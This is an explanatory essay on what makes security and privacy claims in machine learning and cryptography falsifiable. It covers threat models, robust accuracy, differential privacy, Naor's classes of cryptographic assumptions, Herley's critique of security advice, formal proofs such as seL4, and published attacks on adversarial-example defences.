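# Falsifiability of claims in machine learning security and privacy research

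## What makes a security or privacy claim testable

To build a machine learning system, a developer runs a training algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters, often millions of numbers, until the model's outputs fit many examples. Attackers may doctor a photograph to fool a face recogniser, or query a medical model to find out whose records were used to train it. A defence is a change that developers make to the model, its training or the software around it to stop such attacks.

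NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes a history of published defences that their authors had tested only against fairly weak attackers and that stronger attacks later broke. A clear break shows that a defence has failed, but if its authors never said what would count as failure, they can answer any attack by replying that it misses the point. An experiment can settle the matter only if the claim is falsifiable, which means that some possible experiment would show it to be false.

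The idea of falsifiability comes from the philosophy of science. Popper (1957), in *Science*, argued that a good theory forbids certain things to happen, so that observing one of them refutes it. Einstein's theory of gravitation could have been refuted in 1919 if photographs of an eclipse had shown no bending of starlight near the sun. Popper considered it a flaw for a theory to be compatible with every conceivable observation, however many confirmations its followers collect. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, applied this to machine learning defences, which are often "either not falsifiable or trivially falsifiable" without a stated attacker.

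### The attacker and the property

A threat model states the goals, knowledge and capabilities of the attacker that a defence should withstand. The standard example is an attack on an image classifier, a program that assigns a label to a picture. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker may want any wrong label or a particular one. The difference matters when there are many labels, because mistaking a German shepherd for a closely related class may be a trivial error. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, therefore tested defences on one large photograph collection by measuring how often they could force the classifier to output a label chosen at random beforehand.

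An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker knows the model and its parameters in full, to black-box access, where the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. Definitions of both terms vary. NIST includes the training data in white-box knowledge, while Athalye and colleagues gave their white-box attacker the architecture, the parameters and the defence, but not the random values that a randomised defence draws when it runs. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, found one paper whose black-box attacker knew all the features the classifier used, and another whose black-box attacker had only the raw data. A commercial malware detector may fit neither term if its architecture is public but its training data and some of its features are not. To remedy this, Suciu and colleagues stated separately which features,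 which learning algorithm and which training examples the attacker knows, and which features the attacker can change.

The attacker's capabilities also include how far they may alter an input and how many queries they may send. Some limit on these capabilities is necessary, since an attacker who can replace the whole picture can always change the label.

The security or privacy property states precisely what the attacker should be unable to do or learn. A break is an attack that violates this property while staying within the threat model. Suppose a paper claims that its classifier labels images correctly even after small changes. Repainting an image falls outside the threat model, and working out which photographs were in the training data doesn't violate the property, so neither contradicts the claim. Athalye and colleagues kept to the stated limits of each defence they attacked, although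 exceeding them would often have been easier, because only an attack within those limits could show that the original claims were wrong.

### "Our model is robust"

The claim that a classifier is robust to adversarial examples is hard to test if it sets no limits on the attacker. If an attacker fools the model with a large change to the input, the claim's defenders can reply that they meant small changes. If the change is small but the attacker found it by studying the model's parameters, they can reply that no real attacker would have the parameters. No observation can refute the claim if it is read charitably enough to allow such replies. Read literally, with no limits on the attacker, the claim is false of every classifier, because a large enough change fools any of them.

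For comparison, Athalye and colleagues offered a specimen of a complete claim: 90% accuracy when the attacker has full white-box access and may change each pixel by at most 0.031. Pixel values here run from 0 to 1, so 0.031 is about 8 steps on the usual scale of 256. The 90% is a robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly when each may be altered within the stated limit. For a model f and n test images, where image xᵢ has the true label yᵢ,

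robust accuracy = (1/n) × (number of images xᵢ such that f(x′) = yᵢ for every permitted x′),

and an altered image x′ is permitted if no pixel value in it differs from the original by more than 0.031. The word "every" does the work, since a single permitted alteration that fools the model is enough to lose the image.

On a test set of 10,000 images, the claim is false if somebody finds permitted alterations that make the model mislabel 1,001 of them, however long the search takes. It is also false if the model mislabels 1,001 unaltered images, because a change of zero is permitted. However, 500 successful alterations do not falsify the claim, because it allows for up to 1,000. Nor does any number of successes that needed a change of 0.05, which is larger than the claim permits.

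A single successful attack refutes a robustness claim, but establishing the claim requires showing that no attack permitted by the threat model can succeed. The accuracy measured under any particular attack is therefore only an upper bound on the defence's robust accuracy, which may be far lower. The bound means little unless the attack was a serious attempt to break the defence, so evaluators ask for adaptive attacks. These are designed after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and are restricted only by the threat model.

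### Privacy as an inequality

Privacy claims can also be vague, as in "the model does not reveal personal data". This might rule out membership inference, an attempt to decide whether a given record was in a model's training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If researchers trained the model on patients with a rare disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

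Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define membership inference as a game. A challenger trains a model on a sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the attacker a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same source. The attacker may query the model and draw more data from that source, and wins by correctly identifying the result of the coin flip. In the version in *SoK* (2022), a survey of such games, the attacker receives the trained model itself, so changing the threat model changes the written procedure. Random guessing wins half the time, and any advantage over it counts as leakage.

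The metric used to score a security game matters as much as the game's rules. Carlini and colleagues compared two hypothetical attacks that both have an average accuracy of 50.05%. One identifies a known 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about everybody. The second is practically useless, but the first completely exposes the people it identifies. A developer's claim that no attack would exceed 51% average accuracy would be testable, but it would remain true even if the first attack exposed those people.

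Differential privacy is a stricter property, and it covers every kind of output, trained models included. A randomised algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ only in that one of them includes a certain person's data, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here Pr is the probability over M's own random choices, and M(D) ∈ S means that running M on D gives an output in the set S. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much likelier one person's data can make any outcome: at ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, at ε = 1 about 2.7. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions, and it must be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data, or else an algorithm could satisfy the inequality while publishing a few people's complete records. (Work on adversarial examples often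 uses ε for the pixel limit, which is unrelated.)

An old survey technique illustrates the inequality. Each respondent to an embarrassing yes-or-no question secretly flips a coin. On tails, the respondent answers truthfully. On heads, the respondent flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. People whose true answer is yes therefore say "yes" with probability 3/4, and the others say it with probability 1/4. For either answer, the larger probability is three times the smaller, so the technique satisfies the inequality with δ = 0 and ε = ln 3, about 1.1, for changes to one respondent's true answer. If an inspector ran the procedure many times and found "yes" rates of 90% and 10% for the two groups, the ratio would be 9, and a claim of ε = 1.1 would be false.

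Membership inference provides a similar check on a trained model. If S is the set of models for which an attack reports that a person's data was used, the left side of the inequality is the probability of that report when the data was in the training set (the true positive rate), and the probability on the right is the probability of that report when it was not (the false positive rate). A developer's claim that ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 implies that an attack with a 1% false positive rate across training runs has a true positive rate of at most about 2.7%. A true positive rate of 10% at the same false positive rate, measured over enough runs to make luck an unlikely explanation, would refute the claim.

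Differential privacy limits what can be learned about a person because they took part, so an unwelcome discovery that would have been made without their data does not falsify the claim. A health study may establish that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer may draw conclusions about a particular smoker, but the study would have reached nearly the same result without that smoker's record. A complete claim also has to say what counts as one person's data. If a developer protects single photographs at ε = 1 with δ = 0, somebody who contributed ten of them is guaranteed only ε = 10, which allows an outcome to be up to about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely with their photographs as without them.

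### Four faults

Some claims fall short of this standard because they leave the property undefined. Researchers may write that their method "hides" the training images without saying what an attacker must be unable to recover. If someone then reconstructs a blurred but recognisable face, nobody can say whether the method has failed. Critics made this complaint about InstaHide, a 2020 scheme for training on disguised images.

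In some claims, the property is clear but the attacker is unspecified. A recent example is distillation, in which a rival trains a "student" model on a commercial model's answers. Some defences alter the answers so that the student learns badly from them, and the student's test score is easy to measure. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found that the same defence looked effective or ineffective depending on how many queries they allowed the attacker and whether the attacker could dictate the opening of each answer. They concluded that the published score on its own described the assumed attacker and not the defence.

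A claim can also be so broad that anything refutes it. NIST gives the example of a software vendor who guarantees that nobody will ever be able to re-identify a person in a database. Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* to help organisations assess promises of this sort. Differential privacy doesn't offer an absolute guarantee, since for any ε above zero some outputs may be likelier with a person's data than without. Refuting an absolute promise is easy and teaches little, because careful and careless products both fail it.

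Finally, researchers may change a claim after an attack refutes it. Popper observed that supporters of a refuted theory sometimes reinterpret it so that the refutation no longer applies, which lowers its scientific standing. Narrowing a claim is legitimate if researchers acknowledge the change. Athalye and colleagues attacked a defence that transformed images before classifying them, and reduced its accuracy to zero. After corresponding with its authors, they noted that it might hold up better against an attacker who lacked the exact details of the transformation. The original claim remains refuted, and this new claim about a weaker attacker needs its own test.

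### Untestable, false and badly tested

A testable claim can still be false, as happened with thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018. The method replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. The original paper reported 80% accuracy on a standard set of small images when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031. Athalye and colleagues reproduced that figure using the paper's own attack, then wrote a better attack within the same limit that reduced accuracy to 30%.

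The paper also tested its claim badly, as its own results suggest. Images altered using a different model, without the defended model's parameters, reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while a white-box attack left it at 80%. An attacker with full knowledge should do at least as much damage as one without it, so the white-box attack was evidently a poor one. A bad test gives readers little reason to believe a claim is either true or false. A better experiment can fix that, but no experiment can fix an untestable claim. Ten failed attacks on a scheme with no stated property show only that those ten attacks failed, without a definition of what success would have been.

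A precise claim can also hold up when tested. Athalye and colleagues applied their attacks to adversarial training, which teaches a model to classify altered images correctly by including them in its training. The attacks reduced the model's accuracy to 47% under changes of 0.031. That accuracy is modest, but it did not contradict the original claims for the method.

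## How cryptography and computer security came to ask for refutable claims, 1883 to 2017

Cryptographers dealt with vague claims of security long before machine learning researchers did. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught in Paris, argued in an essay on military ciphers that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy gets hold of the whole system except the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. A designer who accepts this rule, known as Kerckhoffs's principle, can't dismiss an attack because the attacker knew how the system worked. Evaluators in machine learning now apply the same rule when they ask for adaptive attacks. In *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges* (2003), the Israeli cryptographer Moni Naor traced the idea that public scrutiny improves cryptographic schemes back to Kerckhoffs, but thought that the field had acted on it in earnest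 only since the 1970s.

### Forging a signature

An attack needs a stated goal before anyone can say that it succeeded, even when everybody knows how the system works. Cryptographers state the goal with a security game, a written procedure between a challenger and an attacker that includes a rule for deciding who has won. With digital signatures, for example, a signer uses a private key to compute a signature on a message, and anybody can check it with the matching public key. The claim that nobody can forge a signature does not specify whether the attacker may see other signatures first, or whether a signature on gibberish counts as a forgery.

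Naor takes the accepted definition from a 1988 paper by Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest. The game runs as follows:

1. The challenger generates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one.
2. The attacker chooses a message and receives a valid signature on it. The attacker may repeat this many times, and may choose each message after studying the earlier signatures.
3. The attacker submits a message and a signature, and wins if the signature is valid and the challenger never signed that message.

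The scheme is secure if no attacker who runs for at most a time t wins with a probability above ε. (This ε is a probability of success, unrelated to the ε of differential privacy.)

These rules favour the attacker. Few real signers would sign whatever a stranger sent them, and a forged signature on a meaningless message is of little use to a thief. But the rules also leave the designer with fewer objections to an attack, as the simplest RSA signature scheme shows. In RSA, a cryptographic system from 1978, the public key is a number N, which is the product of two secret primes, and an exponent e. The message is a number m, and its signature is a number s such that sᵉ leaves the remainder m when divided by N.

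With a toy RSA key of N = 55 and e = 3, the signature on 2 is 18, because 18³ = 5,832 leaves the remainder 2 when divided by 55. The signature on 3 is 42. An attacker who has asked for both multiplies them to get 756, which leaves the remainder 41. Since 41³ leaves the remainder 6, 41 is a valid signature on 6, which the signer never signed. The attacker has won the game, so the scheme is insecure by its own definition, even if nobody cares about the number 6. Practical RSA signatures avoid the problem by scrambling each message before signing it.

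### Naor's challenges

Cryptographers can seldom prove that no attacker will win such a game. Usually they prove that the system is secure if some assumption about a hard mathematical problem is true. Naor illustrated the weakness of this method with a story in which Alice tells Bob that she has invented a signature scheme with very short signatures. Bob asks what assumption it rests on. Alice says it uses two new functions and assumes that forging a signature is hard even for someone who has seen many others. Bob can't tell whether this assumption is any weaker than the statement "this signature scheme is secure".

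Naor proposed sorting assumptions by how hard it would be to expose a false one with a public challenge, a puzzle that anybody may try to solve. The designer needs a challenge distribution, which is a rule for generating puzzles at random, and a verifier, which is a procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed answer to a puzzle. If the assumption is false, some solver, which Naor calls a falsifier, must be able to solve a random puzzle almost every time, without needing vastly longer than it takes to break the assumption. Conversely, anyone who can solve the puzzles must be able to break the assumption, because otherwise a solution would not show that the assumption is false.

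Naor's three classes differ mainly in how much work the verifier must do. Suppose ε is one in a million, and such an assumption is false if some attacker succeeds with a probability even slightly above ε. For an efficiently falsifiable assumption, the work of generating a puzzle and checking an answer depends on the logarithm of 1/ε, which is about 20. For a falsifiable assumption, it may depend on 1/ε itself, which is a million. For a somewhat falsifiable assumption, it may also depend on how long the falsifier takes, because the verifier may have to run the falsifier's program.

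Factoring belongs to the first class. The assumption is that nobody, given the product of two large random primes, can find the primes within time t with a probability above ε. Publishing one such product as a challenge is not an adequate test. If two products in every million are easy to factor, the assumption is false, but the published product is almost certainly a hard one and nobody will notice. Publishing millions of products would solve this but make the puzzle enormous. Naor instead publishes a hash function, which turns a long number into a shorter one, and a target value, and asks for two primes of the right size whose product hashes to the target. So many products hash to the target that some easy ones are very likely among them, and the puzzle remains short. The verifier checks that both numbers are prime, multiplies them and applies the hash function.

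The RSA assumption is that nobody can find a number a such that aᵉ leaves a given remainder s when divided by N. Finding one amounts to forging a signature on s in the simple scheme above without seeing any other signatures. The hashing trick fails here because a falsifier who could pick any N that hashed to the target might pick a prime, for which the problem is easy. Unlike a solution to the factoring puzzle, a solution to the RSA puzzle doesn't show that N has the right form. The challenger therefore has to generate about 1/ε proper values of N, publish them all, and ask for a solution to any one. This makes the assumption falsifiable, but Naor knew no simple way to make it efficiently falsifiable.

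In Difference RSA, the attacker looks for two numbers x and y such that xᵉ − yᵉ leaves a given remainder. The attacker may first see many other pairs with this property, choosing one number in each pair. A fixed puzzle cannot include the answers to questions the falsifier has not yet asked, so the verifier must run the falsifier's program about 1/ε times with fresh keys, answer its questions, and check whether it ever produces a new pair. Difference RSA is therefore only somewhat falsifiable. Naor put the security of signature schemes in the same class, because the attacker in the forgery game also chooses the questions. The security of common ciphers such as AES also belongs in this class. Naor considered designing an equally fast cipher with a short challenge the most outstanding open problem raised by the classification.

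The knowledge-of-exponent assumption fits none of the classes. Everyone knows two numbers g and h, where h is g raised to a secret power, and all the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. The task is to produce a pair gᶻ and hᶻ. One way is to pick z and raise both numbers to that power. The assumption is that this is the only way, so anyone who produces such a pair must know z. Formally, for every program that produces such pairs, there is a second program that produces the same pairs along with z.

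Suppose a critic writes a program that produces valid pairs and shows no trace of z. A defender of the assumption can reply that the second program exists but nobody has found it yet. To refute the assumption, the critic would have to show that no such program exists, which a verifier cannot check by running a program. Factoring is different because the assumption there is that a certain program does not exist, so one example would refute it.

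Naor's classes don't entirely answer Bob, because "this signature scheme is secure" is itself somewhat falsifiable, so Alice's assumption could fit one of the classes and still be circular. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complained that cryptographers were introducing many new assumptions that were hard to interpret and sometimes hard to separate from the schemes that used them. Following Naor, they proposed their own classification, based on the principle that an assumption should be independent of the construction it supports. Factoring meets this standard, since mathematicians studied it long before anyone built a cipher on it.

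### A defence without a verifier

Some machine learning defences lack parts that Naor's challenges require, such as a verifier. The claim that a method "hides" its training photographs has no verifier, whereas a claim of 90% accuracy under a stated limit on pixel changes can be verified with a few lines of code that check the size of each change and count the wrong labels.

The designer of a verifier would have to decide what hiding means. One verifier might accept a reconstruction whose pixels differ from the original by less than 5% on average. Another might accept it if a person can use it to pick the original out of 100 photographs. A blurred face could fail the first test and pass the second. If the verifier accepts only perfect copies, the challenge may remain unsolved even though the method exposes everybody's face, which violates Naor's condition that a false assumption must make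 the puzzle solvable. A designer who selects the photographs by hand may also select ones that are unusually hard to recover. Public challenges for InstaHide and NeuraCrypt, two schemes for training on disguised data, raised these questions, and so do bounties for defeating the safeguards of language models.

### Sufficient and necessary precautions

Naor dealt with claims that attacks will fail. Security experts also make claims about what users must do, and Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) that no observation can refute these. His main example was passwords. Let Y be the set of passwords that will keep attackers out, and X the set that follow some rule, such as having at least eight characters including digits and symbols.

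The claim that a password rule is sufficient for security means that every password that follows the rule is secure, so one failure refutes it. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime’s Impact and Cybersecurity’s Effectiveness* (2017), Herley gave the example of a long random password, which is not enough to protect an account if a thief records it with a keylogger, a program that logs what the user types.

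If the rule is necessary, no password that breaks it is secure. To refute this, a critic would have to produce a secure password that breaks the rule. But a password is secure only if it will also keep attackers out in the future, and nobody can observe that. Herley had used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but a believer in the rule can answer that the attack hasn't happened yet.

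The same observations support the claim that a precaution is sufficient and the claim that it is necessary, so an adviser with evidence for the first can start making the second without risk of contradiction. New attacks can then add precautions to the list of advice, but no observation can remove one. Herley cited a calculation that a user who follows the rule of choosing a different password for each account, with 100 accounts and random passwords of modest strength, has to memorise 4,525 random bits, equivalent to the first 1,362 digits of π.

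A milder claim, that a precaution improves security, can also escape refutation. If users who follow the advice suffer as many thefts as users who don't, its supporters can say that the precaution is a second line of defence that hasn't been needed yet, or that the attack is too rare to show up in the data. Herley proposes stating in advance the conditions under which the precaution should make a visible difference. An adviser might claim, for example, that after thieves steal a company's password file, customers who followed the advice will lose fewer accounts over the next year than those who didn't. Equal losses in a large enough sample would refute that claim.

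Password policy rested for decades on a testable prediction about users' behaviour that few people tested. In 2017, Herley and van Oorschot's *Science, Security, and the Elusive Goal of Security as a Scientific Pursuit* traced the advice to include digits and symbols to a paper from the late 1970s, which assumed that the rule would push users towards random-looking passwords. That earlier paper also advised companies to store passwords only in scrambled form, which made it hard to see what users were choosing. Researchers measured the effect about three decades later and found that the rule did not work as predicted.

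### What can happen and what will happen

Herley rejected one response to his argument, which is to call a system insecure if something bad can happen to it, whether or not it ever does. Nobody can observe that a bad outcome is impossible, so this definition would make a secure system no easier to recognise. He also considered it a tautology to say that something bad can happen without a certain precaution, because this means only that whatever the precaution doesn't rule out remains possible. He criticised a textbook for claiming that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can", since many possible attacks never happen.

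The charge of tautology is fair for claims that don't describe the attacker, but too strong for those that do. One claim that does is that a thief who has the retailer's file of scrambled passwords can find any password of six lowercase letters within an hour. There are 26⁶, or about 309 million, such passwords, so a program that makes a million guesses a second can try them all in about five minutes. If the scrambling method is so slow that the thief can make only one guess a second, trying them all takes almost ten years and the claim is false. Anybody can test this without waiting for a real thief. Herley accepted that a cracking tool could compare passwords in this way, and objected only to treating the result as a forecast of actual thefts.

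Most claims about machine learning defences likewise concern what a specified attacker can do. A high robust accuracy doesn't measure how often anyone will obtain a model's parameters and choose to mount a white-box attack.

Herley found a similar asymmetry in the assumptions behind a threat model. If designers assume that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But if they assume that attackers can do something, such as steal the password file, no observation will show that they were too pessimistic, because the theft may still happen. Critics who consider a threat model too harsh can argue that such attacks are rare or costly, but they can't refute it the way a successful attack refutes a claim of robustness.

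### An unbroken challenge

Nobody can observe that a system is secure, so an unsolved public challenge can be evidence of security but not proof. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely somebody was to solve the challenge if the system were weak. Herley and van Oorschot refer to the philosopher Deborah Mayo's notion of a severe test, which a claim would be unlikely to pass if it were false.

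Suppose you initially think a scheme is as likely to be weak as strong, and that nobody could solve the challenge if it were strong. If experts have tried hard enough to have had a 90% chance of cracking a weak scheme, their failure reduces the probability that it is weak from 50% to about 9%. If hardly anyone has tried, and that chance was only 10%, the probability falls only to about 47%. It never reaches zero, however long the challenge goes unsolved. Naor's classes leave out this history of attempts, which he acknowledged is a major reason to trust an assumption. A challenge lets people build up such a history, but doesn't guarantee that anyone will try.

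RSA-260, a 260-digit product of two primes, is one of the challenge numbers that RSA Laboratories published in 1991 for anyone to factor. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, an entry in an online catalogue of primes, recorded that Eric Lu factored it on 3 September 2026. The previous record, for the 250-digit RSA-250, dated from February 2020. So 35 years without a solution had not shown that RSA-260 was impossible to factor. The solution doesn't show that factoring is easy in general, either, because RSA-260 is 862 bits long, while SciTechDaily, reporting on the earlier records, gave 2,048 bits as the minimum for RSA keys in practice. Nadia Heninger, a computer scientist on the team that set those records, explained that researchers need them to update recommendations on key sizes.

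Naor also noted that an assumption limits the attacker to a time t, but the verifier sees only the answer and can't tell how long it took. Someone with more computing power than the designer expected may solve the puzzle by brute force without contradicting the formal assumption. The designer would still have reason to worry, having presumably chosen t to exceed what any real attacker could manage.

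### Proofs and real systems

Some researchers argue that security needs proof because observation can't establish it. Herley and van Oorschot quote the cryptographer Hugo Krawczyk, who wrote that no measurement or simulation can show that attacks on a cryptographic scheme are infeasible, and that only a formal mathematical model can. They agree with him about measurement but reply that a proof can't show that attacks on a real system are infeasible either. A theorem follows with certainty from its assumptions, but only observation can show whether a particular computer satisfies them.

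They gave the example of SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. Researchers had proved a variant of it secure, and others then found an attack. The attackers sent small pieces of encrypted data, and the receiving computer's reactions to errors revealed a little of the hidden text each time. The mathematical model had left out the different ways real software reports errors. The attack exposed no mistake in the proof, but people who took "provably secure" to describe the software were wrong. Even within its model, a proof may guarantee very little. Herley and van Oorschot cite work by the mathematicians Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, who found cases where, at the recommended key sizes, the proof guaranteed only that an attack would take more than a tiny fraction of a second.

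The best-known proofs about software concern seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that keeps a computer's other programs separate. Klein (2009) reported a proof that seL4's code meets its specification, and listed what the proof assumed was correct: the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware. Trustworthy Systems, the team behind the kernel, warns on its page *The Proof* that proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

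Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, describe a case where this difference mattered. In November 2012, after 3.5 person-years of work, a team finished a proof that the seL4 kernel prevents unwanted flows of information between programs it is supposed to isolate. The team wrote that the proof might still hold if the processor had extra memory that the kernel never read and failed to clear. Within a month, Anna Lyons found such a leak on the processor design for which the team had verified the kernel, and one program could have used it to signal to another. The theorem was still true and the team had published its limits, so the leak did not count as a break by the standards of a security game, but a customer who had heard only that seL4 provably isolates programs would still have been misled.

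Defenders of formal methods don't claim that proofs cover everything. The seL4 project argues that verification can prove the absence of a specified kind of bug, whereas testing can only reveal bugs. Murray and van Oorschot quote Gerwin Klein's explanation that the proof took 7,500 lines of code "out of the equation", leaving reviewers and attackers to concentrate on the rest. Herley and van Oorschot also thought that a proof was valuable because it concentrated doubt on its assumptions. If those assumptions are published, an experiment might refute any of them. For instance, seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists an assumption about side channels (leaks through things like timing) and specifies that only the confidentiality proof depends on it.

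Böhme (2024), in *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, agreed that a formal guarantee may fail to hold for the real system, but thought the gap between them could be narrowed. He proposed that researchers look for attacks on verified systems, use each one to correct both the system and the method of verification, and repeat. His example is Spectre, an attack made public in January 2018, which recovers secrets from small differences in how long a processor takes to run code. Böhme considered it a violation of seL4's guarantee of confidentiality. The original proof had left timing out of its scope, however, so it would be more accurate to say that Spectre showed users needed a property the theorem did not cover. A later proof that covered timing would be a new and stronger claim.

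### Is falsifiability the right standard?

In *Practicing a Science of Security* (2017), Spring, Moore and Pym replied to Herley and van Oorschot that their emphasis on falsification came from an outdated philosophy of science. They argued that scientists in fields such as biology and sociology often explain how a mechanism works rather than state a general law that one observation could overturn. Case studies, experiments and models may each support part of such an explanation. They also objected that Popper said little about how to design a reliable observation, which is often the harder problem. But they agreed that researchers should make their claims explicit.

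This is a good objection to using falsifiability as the test of whether all security research is scientific. An account of why people ignore browser warnings may be valuable even if no single experiment could refute it. The objection has less force when the claim is that a defence keeps 90% accuracy against attacks within a stated limit, because the designers have named the figure an attacker has to beat.

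A refutation also depends on assumptions about the test. Herley and van Oorschot acknowledged that an observation can conflict with a theory because the equipment was faulty or measured the wrong thing. Someone who reports a successful attack on an image classifier assumes that they loaded the right model, scaled the pixels as its designers did and correctly measured the changes to the images. If they publish their code and the altered images, the designers can check these assumptions before deciding whether their own claim is false.

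## Defences for image classifiers and the demand for stated threat models, 2013 to 2020

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a neural network could label a photograph correctly but mislabel an altered copy that people could not tell from the original. Many researchers saw this as a security problem and proposed defences. To test a defence, they usually ran published attacks on the defended model and counted the images it still labelled correctly. Hardly anyone designed an attack for the particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, put the share of defences tested this way at close to zero in 2017.

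One popular test was the fast gradient sign attack, which changes every pixel once, by the full permitted amount. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it to illustrate a theory of why neural networks make these mistakes. In their 2019 guidelines on testing defences, Carlini and colleagues noted that it was never meant to be a strong attack and that many defences stop it almost perfectly. A defence could therefore do well in its own paper's tests and still fail against an attacker who took a hundred smaller steps.

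### An exact definition and a rough estimate

Measuring robustness properly means finding the most damaging image that the attacker could make. Carlini and colleagues expressed this using a loss L, a number that grows as the model's answer gets further from the right label:

worst-case loss = E [ max L(f(x′), y) over every x′ with D(x, x′) < ε ].

Here f is the model, x is an image with the true label y, D measures the distance between two images, and ε is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the changed one. E is the average over images from the same source. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the worst-case loss is the share of images on which an attacker can succeed, which equals one minus the robust accuracy.

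A computer could in principle work this out exactly by trying every permitted image, but there are far too many to try. CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs used in most of these papers, has 3,072 pixel values per image. If each value may move up or down by as many as 8 steps, it has 17 possible settings, and one photograph has about 10^3,780 permitted versions. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, noted that the problem is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method solves every case quickly.

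A random sample of a thousand photographs is enough to estimate a classifier's average accuracy, but it will usually miss a rare failure. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

Serious attacks usually search with the gradient, which shows whether slightly increasing each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The attacker changes every value a little in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change that exceeds the limit, recomputes the gradient and repeats. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 rounds. If the search fails to find the highest loss within the limit, the defence looks stronger than it is.

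### Gradient masking

Some defences stop this search without removing the images that the attacker is looking for. Researchers call this gradient masking. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the model classifies the image. Changing a value from 0.52 to 0.521 then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't tell whether to raise or lower the value. But changing it from 0.54 to 0.56 moves the rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6, and enough changes of that size may still fool the model.

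Athalye and colleagues investigated how many published defences scored well because of this effect. They examined the defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, except two that came with proofs and one that claimed only black-box security. Seven of the remaining nine relied on what they called obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking that follows from the defence's design. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within the threat model that each paper had stated.

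Three of the seven defences had missing or incorrect gradients. The first was thermometer encoding, and Athalye and colleagues attacked it by replacing its steps of ones and zeros with a smooth function. The second cleaned each image before classifying it, for example by compressing it or rebuilding it from patches of other pictures. This step has no useful gradient, so they ran the defence normally to get the model's answer, then computed the gradient as if cleaning had left the image unchanged. Since a cleaned image looks much like the original, this gradient pointed in roughly the right direction. The third, a detector that measured how far an input lay from its neighbours, missed altered images that the model misclassified with high confidence, even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. Its designers told Athalye and colleagues that they hadn't intended it as a defence.

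Two other defences used randomness. One switched off randomly chosen parts of the network, and the other resized each image by a random amount and added a random border. A gradient computed for one random choice is unreliable for the next, so Athalye and colleagues averaged gradients over many choices. The resizing defence had a reported accuracy of 32.8% under the strongest attack its designers tested, and they had dismissed an attack over more of the random choices as computationally impossible. The attack using averaged gradients reduced the accuracy to zero.

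The last two, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used a generative model to turn each input into a similar but more typical image. This took so many steps that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew out of control when computed back through them. PixelDefend's claimed accuracy of 46% fell to 9%. Defense-GAN was only partly broken, since the attack worked on 45% of its images.

The two defences that didn't mask gradients were adversarial training and a variant of it. The variant's designers had tested it with a strong attack and claimed 16% accuracy under changes of up to 0.015, the least impressive claim in the nine papers. Athalye and colleagues measured 15%, making it one of the few claims that held up.

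A reader can often spot gradient masking in a paper's own results. An attack with many steps should do at least as well as an attack with one step, and allowing larger changes to the image should help the attacker. With no limit on the changes, every attack should succeed. If a defence's results violate any of these rules, the attacks in the paper probably failed to find adversarial examples that exist.

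Athalye and colleagues asked researchers to make specific, testable claims, which meant publishing every setting of the defence and preferably the code and the trained model. Only four of the papers they studied had released complete code. According to the 2019 guidelines, they spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them. They also objected to threat models that artificially limit the attacker's computing time. They considered a defence that takes one second to defeat as robust as one that takes ten. A real attacker could easily exceed such limits, unlike the time limit in a cryptographer's security game.

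### The 2019 guidelines

In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues warned that a defence without a threat model is unfalsifiable or trivially falsifiable, and they treated the threat model as part of the defence itself. They thought researchers needed one even when studying adversarial examples for reasons other than security, such as comparing machines with people.

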